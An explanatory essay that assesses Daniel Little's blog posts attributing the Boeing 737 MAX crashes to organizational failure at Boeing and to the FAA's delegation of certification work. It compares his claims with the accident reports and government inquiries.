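# Daniel Little on the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the FAA's delegation of certification

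## What happened to the two aircraft, and who is Daniel Little?

The Boeing 737 MAX is a single-aisle passenger jet, the fourth generation of a design that entered service in the late 1960s. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610, a 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea within 13 minutes of leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, also a 737 MAX, crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 on board. In both cases, flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false sensor reading.

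Aviation authorities around the world grounded the MAX. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator that had certified the design two years earlier, was the last to do so, on 13 March 2019, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote that report after an 18-month investigation. The grounding lasted 20 months.

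Daniel Little, a philosopher of social science at the University of Michigan, began writing about the crashes roughly two weeks after the second one. He attributes them to bad engineering and to organizational failures at Boeing and the FAA, which let Boeing employees do much of the certification work.

### Why the MAX had MCAS

The 737 sits low because it was designed when passengers boarded by stairs and ground crews lifted bags into the hold by hand. The engines on the 737 NG, the generation before the MAX, clear the ground by 17 inches, compared with 29 on Boeing's 757. In 2011, with Airbus offering a more fuel-efficient rival, Boeing chose to put new engines on the old airframe. The new engines were too large for the old position, so Boeing mounted them farther forward and higher.

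This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Engine thrust tended to pitch the nose up further, toward a stall, in which the wing loses lift. Pilots also noticed the resistance weaken as they pulled back on the control column in a wind-up turn, a test maneuver the FAA requires, where the rules call for a smooth force. Boeing considered fixing this with small metal vanes on the wings, found them unsatisfactory, and used software instead.

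MCAS acted on the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. The stabilizer's tilt sets the trim, the pitch the aircraft tends to hold when nobody pushes or pulls on the control column. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigators, the software activated when the autopilot was off, the flaps were up, and the angle of attack exceeded a threshold that varied with Mach number (speed relative to that of sound). It then tilted the stabilizer to bring the nose down, and moved it back once the angle of attack had fallen.

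The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one vane on each side of the forward fuselage, and two flight control computers. Each computer took its reading from the vane on its own side, and the computers alternated running MCAS from flight to flight, so MCAS used data from only one vane on any given flight.

MCAS lacked redundant sensors because Boeing had not rated an unwanted activation as dangerous enough to require them, the House committee found. Boeing's engineers assumed that pilots would treat the event as a runaway stabilizer, a fault pilots already knew, and would respond within four seconds. Boeing had been more cautious with an earlier MCAS on an Air Force refueling tanker. That version used at least two sensors and could move the stabilizer only once per activation, and a pilot could switch it off by pulling back on the stick.

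### One false reading, step by step

The Lion Air flight recorder shows that the left vane read about 21 degrees away from the right one from the takeoff roll onward. A Florida repair shop had worked on the sensor, and KNKT describes tests showing that one switch in the wrong position on the shop's test equipment could introduce a constant offset that later checks would miss. As the aircraft left the ground, the captain's column began to shake, the standard stall warning, and the airspeed and altitude displays on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. An alert that should have shown that the vanes disagreed did not work on this aircraft. MCAS did not activate yet because the flaps were still out.

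Then the crew retracted the flaps, and MCAS trimmed the nose down. The captain could stop and reverse the movement with the electric trim switch on the control wheel. But using the switch also reset MCAS, which trimmed the nose down again if the high reading persisted for five seconds afterward.

Pulling on the column did not help. On other 737s this cuts off any nose-down trim, but Boeing had disabled that cutoff while MCAS was active because MCAS had to trim against a pilot who was pulling. Either of two switches on the center console could cut power to the trim motor. The evening before, a different crew flying the same aircraft with the same fault had cut the power, trimmed by hand and landed. The pilots of flight 610 never cut the power. The first officer spent much of the flight looking for and then reading out the checklist for unreliable airspeed.

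In the less than seven minutes after the pilots retracted the flaps for the last time, the flight recorder logged at least 26 automatic nose-down commands and at least 34 nose-up inputs from the pilots. For most of that time, the pilots' inputs counteracted the automatic commands. About a minute before the crash, the captain handed over control. After that, the nose-up inputs were shorter than the nose-down commands, and the trim moved almost to its nose-down limit.

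On the Ethiopian flight, MCAS activated four times. Ethiopia's investigators attributed the crash to "repetitive and uncommanded airplane-nose-down inputs" caused by false angle-of-attack data, as quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. The US accident investigator, the NTSB, traced the false data to a sensor vane that broke off after hitting an object, most likely a bird, and complained that the Ethiopian report omitted the NTSB's evidence. The sensors on the two aircraft therefore probably failed for unrelated reasons, but MCAS responded to both failures in the same way.

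### How many activations it took

As first designed, MCAS could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees per activation. In March 2016, a year before certification, test pilots found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds. Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

The effect of that change is easy to work out. The cockpit trim scale runs from 0 to about 17 units, one unit to a degree, and 0 is full nose-down. The Lion Air pilots mostly brought the trim back to somewhere above 5 units, so take 5 as the starting point. The number of full activations that use up the remaining travel is

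- at the 2.5-degree limit: 5 ÷ 2.5 = 2
- at the 0.6-degree limit: 5 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 8.3, so the ninth reaches the stop.

Pilots lose control before the stabilizer reaches its stop. Flight 610 began its final rapid descent at about 1.5 units. Under the new limit, the stabilizer passes that point on the second activation, rather than on the sixth as it did under the old limit. In a simulator session after the crash, one participant described the column force as "too heavy" after two full activations with no correction.

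The sum gives the worst case, since 2.5 degrees was the maximum and the actual movement depended on the angle of attack and Mach number. "Uncorrected" here means not fully corrected, because with the vane stuck at a high reading, MCAS fired again only after the pilot used the trim switch, which reset it. By KNKT's description of the logic, MCAS would have activated only once if the crew had never touched the switch. The dangerous response was a short tap, which reset the software without restoring the trim. When the simulator crews used short taps, the mistrim accumulated until they could no longer hold altitude.

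During development, Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activation and, without testing it, judged it no worse than a single activation. Because of the low hazard rating, Boeing did not simulate the full 2.5 degrees of stabilizer movement or repeated false activations, as AirlineRatings reported in *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. The redesign Boeing announced after the crashes removes each of these weaknesses. MCAS now activates only if both sensors agree, does so only once, and never moves the stabilizer further than a pilot can counter with the column.

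### Who does the work, who signs and who checks

Type certification is the FAA's approval of an aircraft's design. The Congressional Research Service, in *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (2021), distinguishes it from production certification, which covers the factory, and airworthiness certification, which each finished aircraft must get. The MAX received an amended type certificate, which is for a modified design whose changes the FAA considers not extensive enough to need a substantially complete new investigation.

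The manufacturer does the engineering, draws up certification plans, runs the tests and writes the documents that are supposed to show compliance. For a system like MCAS, the most important document is the safety assessment, in which engineers work out how the system can fail and rate the severity of each failure. The top rating, "catastrophic", means multiple deaths and normally the loss of the aircraft. The House committee quotes FAA guidance, written for smaller aircraft, that no single component's failure should cause a catastrophe. If engineers rate a sensor failure too low, this guidance therefore gives them no reason to add a second sensor.

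Someone must then find that the documents satisfy the rules. An FAA engineer may do this, but often someone else does. Federal aviation agencies have relied on private individuals for inspection and testing since the 1920s, and for decades the FAA appointed them one by one. A 2005 regulation created Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which the FAA gives certification powers to a company as a whole. The manufacturer pays the members of its ODA unit, whom Boeing also calls authorized representatives, but they are legally independent of it when they make findings for the FAA.

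The FAA argues that delegation frees its own staff for safety-critical and novel matters. The agency can withdraw a delegation at any time or reverse a delegate's decision. But it may not have enough staff to do so. The Congressional Research Service put the staff of the Seattle office that mainly oversees Boeing's airliners at about 40.

By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. It at first kept approval of the two safety analyses that covered MCAS. In December 2016 it accepted one of them and delegated final approval to Boeing's ODA, whose members are Boeing employees acting for the FAA. In January 2017 it rejected a revision of the other because some information needed correcting, but delegated final approval of the corrected version to the ODA as well. The FAA certified the MAX in March. How much the agency's engineers understood about MCAS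 when they delegated these approvals is one of the central disputes of the case.

### Little and the dates of his posts

Little is a professor of philosophy at the University of Michigan's Dearborn campus and of sociology and public policy at Ann Arbor. He studies how social science explains things, and in particular what institutions are and how they act. Little (2020), in *A New Social Ontology of Government*, asks among other things why dysfunctions persist in government agencies. His blog, Understanding Society, often returns to the organizational causes of technological failure and draws on the sociologists Charles Perrow, Diane Vaughan and Andrew Hopkins. He did not investigate the MAX crashes himself, and he acknowledged that he relied on press accounts. In his blog post *The 737 MAX disaster as an organizational failure*, he calls his account a "preliminary sketch" and notes that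 the formal investigations were still incomplete.

Little published his main posts on the case on six dates, and the information available to him varied considerably between them. The Joint Authorities Technical Review in the table was a panel of the FAA, NASA and foreign regulators that examined how the FAA had certified the flight controls.

| Little's post | Official findings by then | Still to come |
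|---|---|---|
| 27 March 2019 | Indonesia's preliminary report on Lion Air 610 | Ethiopia's preliminary report (April 2019) and every full inquiry |
| 25 May 2019 | Both preliminary accident reports | Both final accident reports and every review of the certification |
| 1 August 2019 | The same | The same |
| 28 October 2019 | NTSB recommendations on assumptions about pilots (September), Joint Authorities Technical Review (11 October), KNKT's final report (25 October) | Internal Boeing emails released at a House hearing (30 October) |
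| 7 December 2019 | The same, plus those emails | Transportation Department reviews (January and June 2020), House committee's final report (September 2020) |
| 12 May 2023 | All of the above, plus Ethiopia's final report (December 2022) | Report of an expert panel that Congress ordered in 2020 (published 2024) |

Little published the first three posts before any inquiry had finished, so where they agree with the official findings, he cannot have been repeating them. But the posts and the findings are not fully independent, because the House committee's staff took several technical facts about the engines and MCAS from the same newspapers Little used.

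Because he wrote early, Little also got some details wrong. His March post on Understanding Society, *Regulatory failure and the 737 MAX disasters*, describes MCAS as software that stepped in to prevent a stall when "a single sensor in the nose" showed too steep an "angle of ascent". He was right on the most important point, that one sensor could set it off. But the aircraft had two sensors, on the sides of the fuselage, and MCAS used them in turn. They measured angle of attack, not angle of climb; an aircraft can be sinking while its wing is at a high angle to the air. According to KNKT, MCAS was meant to make column forces firmer and reduce the tendency to pitch up, which is a narrower purpose than preventing stalls.

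The March post also reports, as a "current suspicion", that the pilots had roughly 40 seconds to recover. That may be right for a crew that never restores the trim, but it does not describe flight 610, whose pilots countered MCAS for more than six minutes. That was long enough to correct the trim more than thirty times, but they never worked out what was moving it.

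## Why does Little call the crashes an organizational failure at Boeing?

Boeing had left MCAS out of the manual it gave to crews, so the pilots of flight 610 could not have looked up what was moving their trim. In his post of 25 May 2019 on Understanding Society, Little asks whether to blame the pilots, the engineers, or the company and its regulator. He mostly blames the company and the regulator. He argues that MCAS could fail in foreseeable conditions because Boeing's managers rushed the design and certification and put cost and speed ahead of their engineers' judgment.

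He lists five signs of dysfunction at Boeing:

- mid-level experts, such as engineers and software specialists, had too little power
- safety oversight had too weak a place in the organization
- cost, schedule and profit came before safety
- executives had divided incentives
- management controls broke down, which led to faulty manufacturing.

Little gives no evidence under these headings, though he links to a video presentation of the case. He calls his sketch preliminary and expects experts to write the proper case study.

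### Perrow, Hopkins and Vaughan

Little names three authors whose work he applies to the case, but he doesn't say which author each of his points comes from. Their best-known arguments are relevant to Boeing in different ways, and not all of them fit the case.

Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that some technologies make serious accidents inevitable. Their parts interact in ways that nobody foresees, and they are tightly coupled, so one event follows another too quickly for anyone to step in. The MAX partly fit this description, because one bad vane set off several warnings as well as MCAS, and the crew had to guess that these had a single cause. But Perrow reserved the term "normal accident" for small failures that combine unexpectedly. He treated a single component failure with predictable results as a more ordinary kind of accident, and a false sensor reading that makes software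 push the nose down looks much like that. Little's use of the word "foreseeable" also supports this reading.

After an explosion killed two workers at Esso's Longford gas plant in Australia in 1998, Esso blamed its operators. Andrew Hopkins asked why the operators had not known better, and found that Esso had trained them poorly, moved its engineers away from the plant and never carried out a hazard study it had planned. His work shows why an explanation of the Boeing crashes should not stop at pilot error.

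Diane Vaughan studied NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. She found that over several years, engineers and managers had come to accept damage to the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster rockets, even though the design did not allow for it. She called this the normalization of deviance. In her account, nobody knowingly gambled with lives to stay on schedule.

Little came to disagree with Vaughan about the Challenger disaster. In November 2019 he wrote the Understanding Society post *O-rings and production pressure* after reading a memoir by Allan McDonald, a manager at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters. The post shows what Little means by production pressure, though it does not mention Boeing. On the eve of the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying with the O-rings colder than 53°F, and the forecast was 22 to 26°F. NASA officials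 objected. Thiokol's executives then met privately, and one of them told the vice president of engineering to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". The engineers had not changed their minds, but NASA was considering a second supplier and had delayed a large contract, which together could have cost Thiokol more than a billion dollars. Little concludes that executives at both organizations put business ahead of safety, and he acknowledges that Vaughan's assessment is "directly at odds" with his.

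If McDonald's account of the Challenger disaster applies to Boeing, its engineers knew of the danger and managers overruled them, whereas Vaughan's account would mean that the engineers played down the danger among themselves.

### The signs and the evidence

The evidence is strongest for the role of business priorities. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing, under pressure to compete with the Airbus A320neo, signed a contract with Southwest Airlines in December 2011 that promised at least $1 million off each MAX if the FAA required simulator training for pilots coming from the 737 NG. By early 2017, Southwest had firm orders for 200 of the planes and options on 191 more. A simulator requirement could therefore have cost Boeing between $200 million and $391 million with Southwest alone.

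The chief project engineer told the committee's staff that avoiding simulator training was a "design objective". In June 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing trim system, because calling it a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". On 30 March 2016, hours after managers approved the more powerful MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. A year later Boeing's chief technical pilot wrote about simulator training, "Boeing will not allow that to happen".

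The Democratic staff's report has a prosecutorial tone, but these points rest largely on Boeing's own emails and on what Southwest told the committee. Indonesia's investigators, KNKT, also listed the missing guidance on MCAS among the factors that contributed to the loss of flight 610. In January 2020 Boeing reversed its position and recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots.

The evidence on mid-level experts is more awkward for Little. There were certainly warnings:

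| Date | Warning inside Boeing | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and called the result "catastrophic" | Boeing repeated the finding in at least six internal documents; the committee found no sign that it told the FAA, airlines or pilots |
| February 2013 | An engineer proposed synthetic airspeed, a computed check on the measured speed, which the 787 already had | Management refused, citing cost and the risk of simulator training |
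| December 2015 | An employee asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor | Boeing delivered the aircraft with MCAS dependent on one |
| June 2016 | After a test flight, engineers raised faulty sensor readings and repeated activation | Colleagues, particularly test pilots, discounted the concerns |

Only the refusal of synthetic airspeed resembles the Thiokol caucus, and it is uncertain whether that system would have saved either flight. The people who dismissed the warnings about MCAS were mostly other engineers and pilots. Asked about repeated activation, one replied "I don't think this is safety", except that a pilot fighting MCAS might end up with "a large mistrim", which describes the end of flight 610 quite well. The chief project engineer said that when he approved the redesign he did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or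 that a test pilot had needed more than 10 seconds. He had good reason to claim ignorance, but if he was telling the truth, he could not have overruled the objections, because they never reached him. Vaughan's account of Challenger fits this part better than the one Little came to prefer.

The evidence also supports Little's point about weak safety oversight. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, and when a test recorded a time more than twice that, someone should have revisited the design. After the 2016 redesign, Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if one or more parts failed. The chief project engineer signed off on key design decisions but supervised no engineers. "None of them worked for me but all of them worked for me," he told the committee's staff.

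Divided incentives have the weakest evidence of the five. The chief project engineer received restricted stock options after the MAX's first flight, as thanks for his work, and senior managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room. Many companies do both. The committee showed what Boeing rewarded, but not that a reward changed any decision about MCAS. Larcker and Tayan (2024), in *Boeing 737 MAX*, also treat the case as a breakdown of leadership and culture, and that broader claim is easier to defend than one about individual executives' pay.

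### Did factory faults bring down either aircraft?

Much of the public evidence for Little's fifth sign emerged after his post. It came from Ed Pierson, a manager at the plant in Renton, Washington, where Boeing assembles the 737. In June 2018 Pierson wrote to the general manager of the 737 program about tired workers and the pressure to keep up output. "Frankly right now all my internal warning bells are going off," he wrote. When they met, Pierson said that the military would stop work over such problems, and by his account the general manager answered that the military is not a profit-making organization. Boeing kept increasing production. In Senate testimony, Pierson (2024) said that before the second crash he had also urged the chief executive and the board to shut the factory down.

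Little was probably right that controls at the factory had weakened. Pierson goes further and says production problems played a key role in both crashes. Boeing has repeatedly denied this, MyJoyOnline reported.

The detailed case for his view is in *Boeing 737 MAX – Still Not Fixed*, a paper on the Senate Commerce Committee's website. Lion Air's aircraft began to show flight-control faults on 9 October 2018, 55 days after delivery and almost three weeks before the airline fitted the miscalibrated sensor. Tests that December found that the original sensor, which Boeing had installed at the factory, was defective. One of the two devices that measured the angle of the sensor's vane had an intermittent break in its wiring and did not work below about 60°C. Later scans traced the fault to a broken wire in a coil.

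This gives manufacturing a real, if indirect, part in the first crash. If the original sensor had worked, Lion Air would have had little reason to replace it. But Collins Aerospace, a supplier, made the sensor, so its broken wire is poor evidence about the assembly line at Renton. The paper is right that KNKT treated a calibration error in the replacement sensor as a fact when tests had shown only that it was possible, and nobody recovered that sensor. But the flight recorder shows the 21-degree offset only on the two flights after the replacement, so the original sensor did not produce the false reading that activated MCAS.

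The Ethiopian aircraft also had a history of faults, including erratic altitude readings when it was less than a month old, and Ethiopia's investigators attributed the sensor failure to production defects. The US and French accident agencies rejected that explanation, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*. The recorded data seem to support the agencies' view. The left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees in three-quarters of a second and stayed far from the right sensor's until the end, which fits a vane breaking off better than wiring that had been malfunctioning for months.

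Little's post lists faulty manufacturing as a symptom of how Boeing was managing itself, and it is a valid one. The post does not claim that bad assembly caused the crashes.

### Pilots and airlines

Little mentions pilot error only as something people had "occasionally" suggested. The accident investigators took it more seriously.

KNKT named nine contributing factors, which the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives reproduces. Five concern the aircraft's design, certification, manuals and alerts, and four concern the repair shop, Lion Air's maintenance and its crews. KNKT listed them in chronological order, so neither the order nor the count is a measure of their importance. Karmini and Mason report in *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* that the chief investigator told reporters the accident might not have happened if any one of the nine had been absent.

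Some of the airline's failures were serious. The Lion Air engineer who installed the sensor recorded no test results, and the photographs he gave investigators showed a different aircraft. Boeing and the NTSB established that his test method would have revealed the offset if he had used it properly. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the previous evening's crew to cut the trim power, and the captain left this out of the maintenance log. KNKT found weaknesses in the flight 610 crew's manual flying, checklist use and communication that instructors had already identified in training.

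The disagreement is sharper in the Ethiopian case. Ethiopia's report blamed Boeing alone. The US and French agencies did not dispute Boeing's role but called pilot error a critical contributing factor. Some people involved in the investigation thought the crew's performance mattered even more than the design, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. The captain had more than 5,500 hours on 737s and the first officer had 207. The captain had reportedly not trained on the airline's MAX simulator. The pilots did cut power to the trim motor, but they then could not move the trim by hand at the speed they had reached, and evidently turned the power back on.

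None of this clears Boeing. Boeing gave MCAS one sensor and counted on pilots to catch its failures, so the design depended on how ordinary crews reacted. A Boeing test pilot had already reacted too slowly in a simulator, even though he knew that MCAS existed. The Lion Air crew that survived had a third pilot to help.

But Hopkins's question, why the operators had not known better, applies to airlines as much as to manufacturers. Known weaknesses in a crew's training, an unrecorded test and an incomplete log are organizational failures too. In his post, Little attributes the pilots' difficulties to poor training and information about the new software. He does not examine Lion Air as an organization, which is a large gap in an account of organizational failure.

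### Other projects under pressure

Other manufacturers had faced a rival and a deadline before Boeing did. Elsewhere on Understanding Society, Little finds that Soviet economic agencies of the 1930s to 1950s suffered many of the same failures as large Western organizations. Dysfunction that common cannot by itself explain something as rare as two crashes of a new airliner within five months. Perrow's theory doesn't explain the crashes either, because it predicts trouble for complex, tightly coupled systems in general.

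People at Boeing considered that a single sensor might fail and that MCAS might activate repeatedly, and they decided that neither was a serious problem. This makes the MAX a poor example of what The MIT Press Reader's *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* calls "rational accidents". These can happen without organizational dysfunction, when experts hold reasonable beliefs that turn out to be wrong because of something nobody thought to test.

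Boeing's other aircraft are a more useful comparison, because a general decline in the company's culture ought to have affected their designs too. Yet Boeing gave its Air Force tanker a more cautious MCAS and gave the 787 synthetic airspeed. One thing that set the MAX apart was the promise that 737 pilots could fly it without simulator training. That promise gave people throughout the program a reason to treat a powerful new function as a small change to an old one, and it still applied when engineers made MCAS stronger. This explanation is also organizational, but it is narrower than Little's and better explains why MCAS in particular went wrong.

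Larcker and Tayan ask in *Boeing 737 MAX* whether Boeing could have afforded to leave the market to Airbus for the extra years a more complete redesign would have taken. If it could not, some of the pressure was unavoidable, and the failure was in the safeguards.

Chance also had a role. Boeing's decisions explain why one false reading could lead to a dive, but a faulty repair and probably a bird determined which flights it happened to. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that an unmodified MAX fleet might suffer about 15 more over its lifetime, so the crashes were not freak events. Little looked only at a project that failed. To show that his five signs predict a design like the MAX's, someone would also have to look for them in projects that turned out well.

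## Why does Little think delegation weakened the FAA's review?

Certification is meant to catch the mistakes manufacturers make under pressure. Little thinks it failed with the MAX largely because the FAA had handed so much of the work to Boeing. In the Understanding Society post *Social ontology of government* (28 March 2019), he wrote that regulatory failure and delegation appeared "at this early stage" to be part of the explanation. By October he thought the press had found a "smoking gun" for regulatory capture, in which an agency serves the industry it oversees instead of the public.

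Little spreads his argument over several posts, in which he says that Boeing's evaluators had a conflict of interest, that the FAA lacked staff and expertise, and that the industry had political power over the agency. Any of these could be true without the others, and the evidence for them varies a good deal.

### Evaluators on the company's payroll

In his March post on Understanding Society, Little objects that delegation gives crucial evaluations to people whose careers depend on the company they are evaluating. His example comes from a 2011 audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general. FAA engineers had doubted the "integrity" of a manufacturer's employee acting for the agency, because the employee had sided with the manufacturer against FAA rules on a fuel system. The audit did not name the manufacturer.

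Little also borrows Perrow's complaint that firms can choose their own inspectors. This fits the FAA's ODA program rather well. After the second crash, the Transportation Secretary set up a special committee of five experts to review the FAA's aircraft certification process. The committee defends delegation in its *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020), but acknowledges that the FAA oversees the appointment of ODA unit members and is not directly involved in selecting them.

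Later evidence supports Little on the general point. In February 2021 the Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded that Boeing's ODA did not ensure that its staff were adequately independent. Gates (2021) reports in *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* that the auditors cited documented cases of Boeing managers pressing for a quick finding of compliance. The auditors also wanted the FAA to look at engineers who settled design details for Boeing and then assessed compliance for the agency. The same month, Boeing agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle two FAA cases that included allegations of undue pressure on ODA staff, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

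But nobody has shown that such pressure affected the approval of MCAS. The inspector general's earlier report, from June 2020, also described problems with Boeing's ODA, but said only that they "may have impacted" the MAX's certification (Department of Transportation OIG, 2020). Insurance Journal (2020) noted that none of these problems related directly to work on the MAX. Boeing could have played down MCAS to a government engineer as easily as to its own employees, so what went wrong can be explained without a conflict of interest among the evaluators.

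### What does the 96% measure?

In *Pervasive organizational and regulatory failures*, his August post on Understanding Society, Little describes the FAA as under-resourced and short of expert staff, and says it delegates 96% of certification work to the manufacturer. He took the figure from a New York Times story about a Senate hearing and doesn't explain what it measures.

The FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 plans, or 87%, by late 2016, so the 96% figure is not for the MAX. It most likely describes Boeing's certification work in general, at a later date.

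The 87% can also mislead because it counts a plan for the flight controls the same as a plan for something minor. According to the special committee, the FAA at first delegated 35 of 93 plans, or 38%. It delegated more as it grew comfortable with the design, which is normal on large projects. But it kept MCAS until near the end, so its engineers were formally responsible for the system for years and still did not understand it.

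The staffing figures support Little's point better than the 96% figure does. Gates reports that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had 47 people, 25 of them engineers or technical project managers. About 1,500 Boeing employees did certification work on the agency's behalf, or 60 for each FAA engineer or technical project manager. The inspector general found that the office's engineers had trouble balancing certification with oversight, in a culture "driven by the demand to meet certification schedules".

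The FAA was also short of expertise. Brookings' *Boeing crisis illustrates risks of delegated regulatory authority* cites an independent task force that found the FAA had limited experience and knowledge, and that the growing complexity of automated systems was a serious challenge for the agency.

### The 2018 Act and quiet politics

In the Understanding Society post *Regulatory delegation at the FAA*, Little calls a New York Times investigation of lobbying the "smoking gun." Natalie Kitroeff and David Gelles reported that Boeing and two trade associations had shaped the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018. Boeing wrote a report on regulation that guided lobbyists and legislators. The industry also helped persuade Senator Maria Cantwell to introduce language that made the FAA give up control of many parts of certification. Cantwell is a Democrat from Washington State, where Boeing builds most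 of its airliners.

Little says the Act requires the FAA to hand over responsibility for almost every aspect of a new aircraft at the start of its development. The agency can take the work back only if an investigation or inspection justifies it. The Act also set up an industry-centered group to oversee the FAA's performance and make recommendations about its employees' pay. A former FAA lawyer told the Times that the Act "mandated regulatory capture".

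Little explains how an industry gets such a law by drawing on *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, a book by the political scientist Pepper Culpepper. Culpepper argues that business managers have recognized expertise, can frame an issue for lawmakers and journalists, and have ready access to the committees that write the rules. These advantages matter most when the public isn't paying attention. In December Little added that the public takes up only a few issues, and only for a while, whereas a company's interest in its own regulation lasts. The 2018 Act fits this account well, because few people outside aviation cared who certified aircraft when President Trump signed it on 5 October 2018, 24 days before flight 610 crashed.

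But the FAA had certified the MAX 19 months before the Act passed. Little concedes that the old rules applied, so the Act cannot explain what the agency missed. At most, it shows how much influence the industry had by 2018, and perhaps earlier.

An earlier law, the 2012 reauthorization act, would have supported Little's argument better. The special committee notes that it also directed the FAA to expand delegation, and Boeing applied for the MAX's certificate in January of that year. The committee takes the act as proof that Congress approved of the practice. To use it as evidence of capture, Little would have to show who had pushed for the delegation language.

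His evidence on the "revolving door" has a similar problem with dates. He names three people who moved between the FAA and the industry:

- Marion Blakey, a former FAA administrator, became head of the Aerospace Industries Association in 2007, before the MAX program began.
- Stephen Dickson, a former Delta Air Lines executive, took over the FAA in August 2019, after both crashes.
- Ali Bahrami ran the FAA office responsible for airliners, left for the same association, where he urged the agency to let manufacturers do as much certification work as possible, and then returned as its top safety official.

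Only Bahrami's career overlaps with the certification of the MAX. That overlap is a fair reason for suspicion, but Little doesn't identify any decision about the aircraft that Bahrami changed.

### Perrow on regulators

Little gets his general theory of regulatory failure from Perrow. In the March post, he draws on a 2015 article in which Perrow complains that American regulators increasingly advise companies and encourage them to monitor themselves. Little returned to Perrow in December in the Understanding Society post *Why do regulatory organizations fail?*

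As Little summarizes Perrow, a regulatory agency fails when its leaders' interests diverge from safety, when powerful outsiders can influence its rules, and when political and economic power protects the industry. Complexity and tight coupling, which Perrow blames for accidents, hardly figure in this explanation. One of his main cases is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which he faults for commissioners with political debts, dependence on a few key legislators, and too few staff for intensive inspection.

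Perrow also claims that almost every recent major industrial accident involved regulatory failure or deregulation. This is hard to test because one can nearly always find something the regulator should have done after an accident has happened, and the claim leaves out weakly regulated plants and aircraft that never had an accident. The MAX case also suggests that Perrow understates the role of technical complexity, because the FAA struggled with the aircraft's systems as well as with its manufacturer.

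In the December post, Little says an outside observer might think some agencies would do better if they were more tightly coupled, with a more direct connection among their scientists, engineers, inspectors and commissioners. This remark fits the MAX better than the theory does, but he doesn't apply it to the FAA or develop it.

### What the FAA knew about MCAS

The Department of Transportation OIG found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. It also found that gaps in the FAA's guidance had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS.

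The FAA relied on the manufacturer to say which changes from an earlier model were significant. Boeing did not list MCAS as a significant change, so the agency did not focus on it, according to the inspector general, as quoted by Gates. FAA officials concentrated on features they considered high-risk, such as the larger engines and the landing gear. The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds* adds that some of the last flight tests in 2016 used the older, weaker version of MCAS.

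When Boeing made MCAS more powerful, it did not send the FAA certification documents describing the change, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). The safety assessment it did submit left out key assumptions about how pilots would react.

Yet some people at the FAA did know about the stronger MCAS. The agency's test pilots learned of it while flying the MAX in the summer of 2016, and Boeing mentioned the change, while playing it down, in briefings to other staff. Insurance Journal reported that the FAA's certification engineers first reviewed the system in detail after the Lion Air crash, and that some of them only then got a full picture of how it worked. This is the kind of poor internal connection Little describes in his remark about coupling.

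In January 2019 the FAA asked Boeing detailed questions in a series of meetings. It then drafted a report concluding that even an independent reviewer could not have fully understood MCAS from the safety assessment. FAA managers were still reviewing the draft when the Ethiopian aircraft crashed, and they never finalized it because they considered it "overtaken by events".

That conclusion is a problem for Little's argument, because the FAA's engineers would have read the same inadequate document if the agency had kept the final approval. But they might have sent it back, as the agency did with another MCAS analysis in January 2017. When the FAA delegated the final approvals, it gave up its last good chance before certification to ask the questions it asked two years later.

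### Was it capture?

Four official inquiries examined the FAA's role in certifying the MAX and explained it quite differently. The table gives the view of the Joint Authorities Technical Review, the international panel, as AVweb's *Review Panel* summarizes it.

| Inquiry | Who carried it out | View of delegation | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Authorities Technical Review, October 2019 | FAA, NASA and foreign regulators | The FAA delegated too much, but should improve the system rather than replace it | The FAA knew too little about MCAS, and nobody evaluated it as a complete, integrated function |
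| Special committee, January 2020 | Five experts chosen by the Transportation Secretary | Appropriate and effective | Outdated assumptions about pilots, fragmented communication, no overall assessment of risk |
| House committee, September 2020 | Democratic staff | Oversight of Boeing was "grossly insufficient" | Regulatory capture, along with Boeing's errors and lack of transparency |
| Inspector general, February 2021 | The Transportation Department's auditors | Unit members lacked adequate independence | Weak guidance, poor communication and an incomplete understanding of MCAS |

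Only the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure attributes the FAA's failure to regulatory capture. Its staff argue that the regulatory system must be fundamentally flawed if an aircraft that complies with the rules crashes twice in five months. That seems right, but a flaw in the system doesn't by itself show that the FAA was captured.

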